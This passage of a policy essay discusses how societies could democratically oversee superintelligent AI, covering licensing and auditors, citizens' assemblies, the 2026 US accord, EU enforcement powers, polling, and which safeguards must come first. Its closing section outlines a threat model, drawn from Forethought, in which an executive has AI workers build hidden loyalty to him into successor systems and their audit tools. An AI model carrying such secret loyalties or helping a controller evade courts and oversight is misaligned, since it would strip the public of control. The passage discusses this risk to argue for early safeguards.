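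Aviation also shows how a licensing system can fail. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, two of which later crashed, killing 346 people. Amodei would let AI models be tested by either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If developers could choose and pay their testers, the testers would have a reason to be lenient.

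Outside auditors normally see only what a company shows them. Evaluators who work inside a company can attend meetings, question staff and notice a project that nobody mentioned. METR's review of Anthropic's internal data was a partial step in this direction.

Government examiners have worked inside the largest American banks for decades, and their record suggests that access alone does not get problems fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors. The Federal Reserve concluded in a review that its supervisors had failed to make the bank fix its problems quickly enough. Evaluators at an AI company would also need someone with the power to act on their findings.

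### Asking citizens

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules an AI should follow. In the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants proposed 1,127 statements and voted on one another's. The researchers turned the popular ones into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and compared the resulting model with one trained on Anthropic's own list. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes.

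Anthropic used the model trained on the public's principles for research, not as the basis of its product. It later adopted one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, asking more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and changing some of the rules they disagreed with. Both companies chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt, so these exercises were consultation rather than democratic control.

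Citizens' assemblies can have more influence if a government commits to acting on the result. Ireland chose 99 citizens at random in 2016 to study abortion law and other subjects. They recommended a change to the abortion law, parliament called a referendum, and 66 per cent of voters approved the change in 2018. France's president promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. An assembly on superintelligence could recommend which uses to forbid, but a law would have to require a vote on its proposals. It could also do little about uses kept secret from it.

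### How binding the measures of 2026 are

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page that sets out four layers: controls on models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

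The companies have since agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that misses a date faces no penalty under the accord. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that such promises can still shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, which could matter in a negligence suit against a company. But the promises mostly concern cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and models that act in unintended ways, and do not address an owner who uses an obedient model to spy on people.

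In June Trump also ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the government was keeping the system's rulebook private in August. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition asked the government to publish it, arguing that the public must be able to oversee the reviews. Democratic control requires at least that the rules be public, since people cannot contest rules they are not allowed to read.

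Amodei groups Illinois's SB 315 with the transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass, which are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. Such a law is binding, but a company can comply by honestly describing a dangerous system. California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, relied instead on an incentive. Developers could choose to have their AI models certified by state-approved private bodies, and certification would give them a defence against some injury lawsuits.

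Congress could also override state laws. A White House framework would do this without creating a new regulator, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The framework was still a proposal in July.

The European Union has the strongest powers of the four. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. These powers apply to models on the European market, so a developer might avoid them by keeping its best system for internal use or leaving Europe.

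### What the public says it wants

Americans have told several pollsters that they want more AI regulation, though the questions differed. The table compares polls from *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), and *AJC poll* (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026).

| Source | Sample | View that people chose | Share |
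|---|---|---|---|
| Millman | 2,980 Americans, October | The government is doing too little to regulate AI | 76% |
| Labow | 2,140 American adults, 24–28 September | AI technology in the US is developing too quickly | 64% |
| Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, 7–15 October | The government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves | Nearly 70% |

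The Georgia question gave people a choice between government regulation and self-regulation, which may have hidden some people's views. One Republican the newspaper interviewed wanted both. None of the three questions was about who should control a superintelligence. Someone who wants more regulation might still oppose a public stake or a citizens' assembly.

Many people who want the government to do more do not trust it. In the poll that Millman reports, 71 per cent did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest on data centres, and 59 per cent said the same of the national government. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts came first with 48 per cent, while 33 per cent picked a new federal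 agency and 21 per cent picked AI companies. These answers suggest more support for independent evaluators than for direct control by ministers.

Many Americans worry about AI's effect on jobs. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which 65 per cent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. Labow found that eight in ten adults thought protecting workers should be a very or extremely important part of the government's approach to AI. But politicians may lose few votes by delaying action, because only 21 per cent of Navigator Research's respondents put AI among their top five issues for the president and Congress, compared with 61 per cent for inflation and the cost of living.

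### What has to come first

Some of these measures can wait. As long as companies still paid taxes and obeyed courts, a legislature could set the level of a basic income, start wage insurance or convene an assembly even after a superintelligence existed. Other measures would need the controller's cooperation once the system was running, and a controller who wanted to escape democratic control would refuse.

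Courts need control over automated weapons before an army depends on them, because a commander with an automated army could stop judges from installing a shutoff switch. Governments also need to buy from several suppliers before they come to depend on one, because a government with only one could do little to force it to make room for others.

Checks for secret loyalties also have to begin early. Forethought describes how a chief executive could order AI workers to make the next generation of systems loyal to him, and those systems would pass the loyalty on to their successors. Auditors who started later might need AI tools to inspect the newest system, and those tools could have the same hidden loyalty.

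Public ownership of a company that builds a superintelligence would help only if someone could still enforce it afterward. A public fund could acquire half of the company beforehand, but its shares would give the public nothing if the company could then ignore the courts.

Some safeguards would be hard for a leader to remove alone. Forethought's examples include government oversight and technically enforced terms of service. Forethought also says that some leaders might consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, so even imperfect safeguards could prevent an attempt.

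Rules can also come too early. Amodei argues that laws written before anyone understood the risks might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers, but he notes that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI could go from a toy to something far more capable than people. Legislators could deal with both problems by creating powers now to inspect, test and stop AI systems, and setting the technical thresholds later. Those powers could also be abused, so courts should be able to review each use, and the powers should expire unless the legislature renews them.
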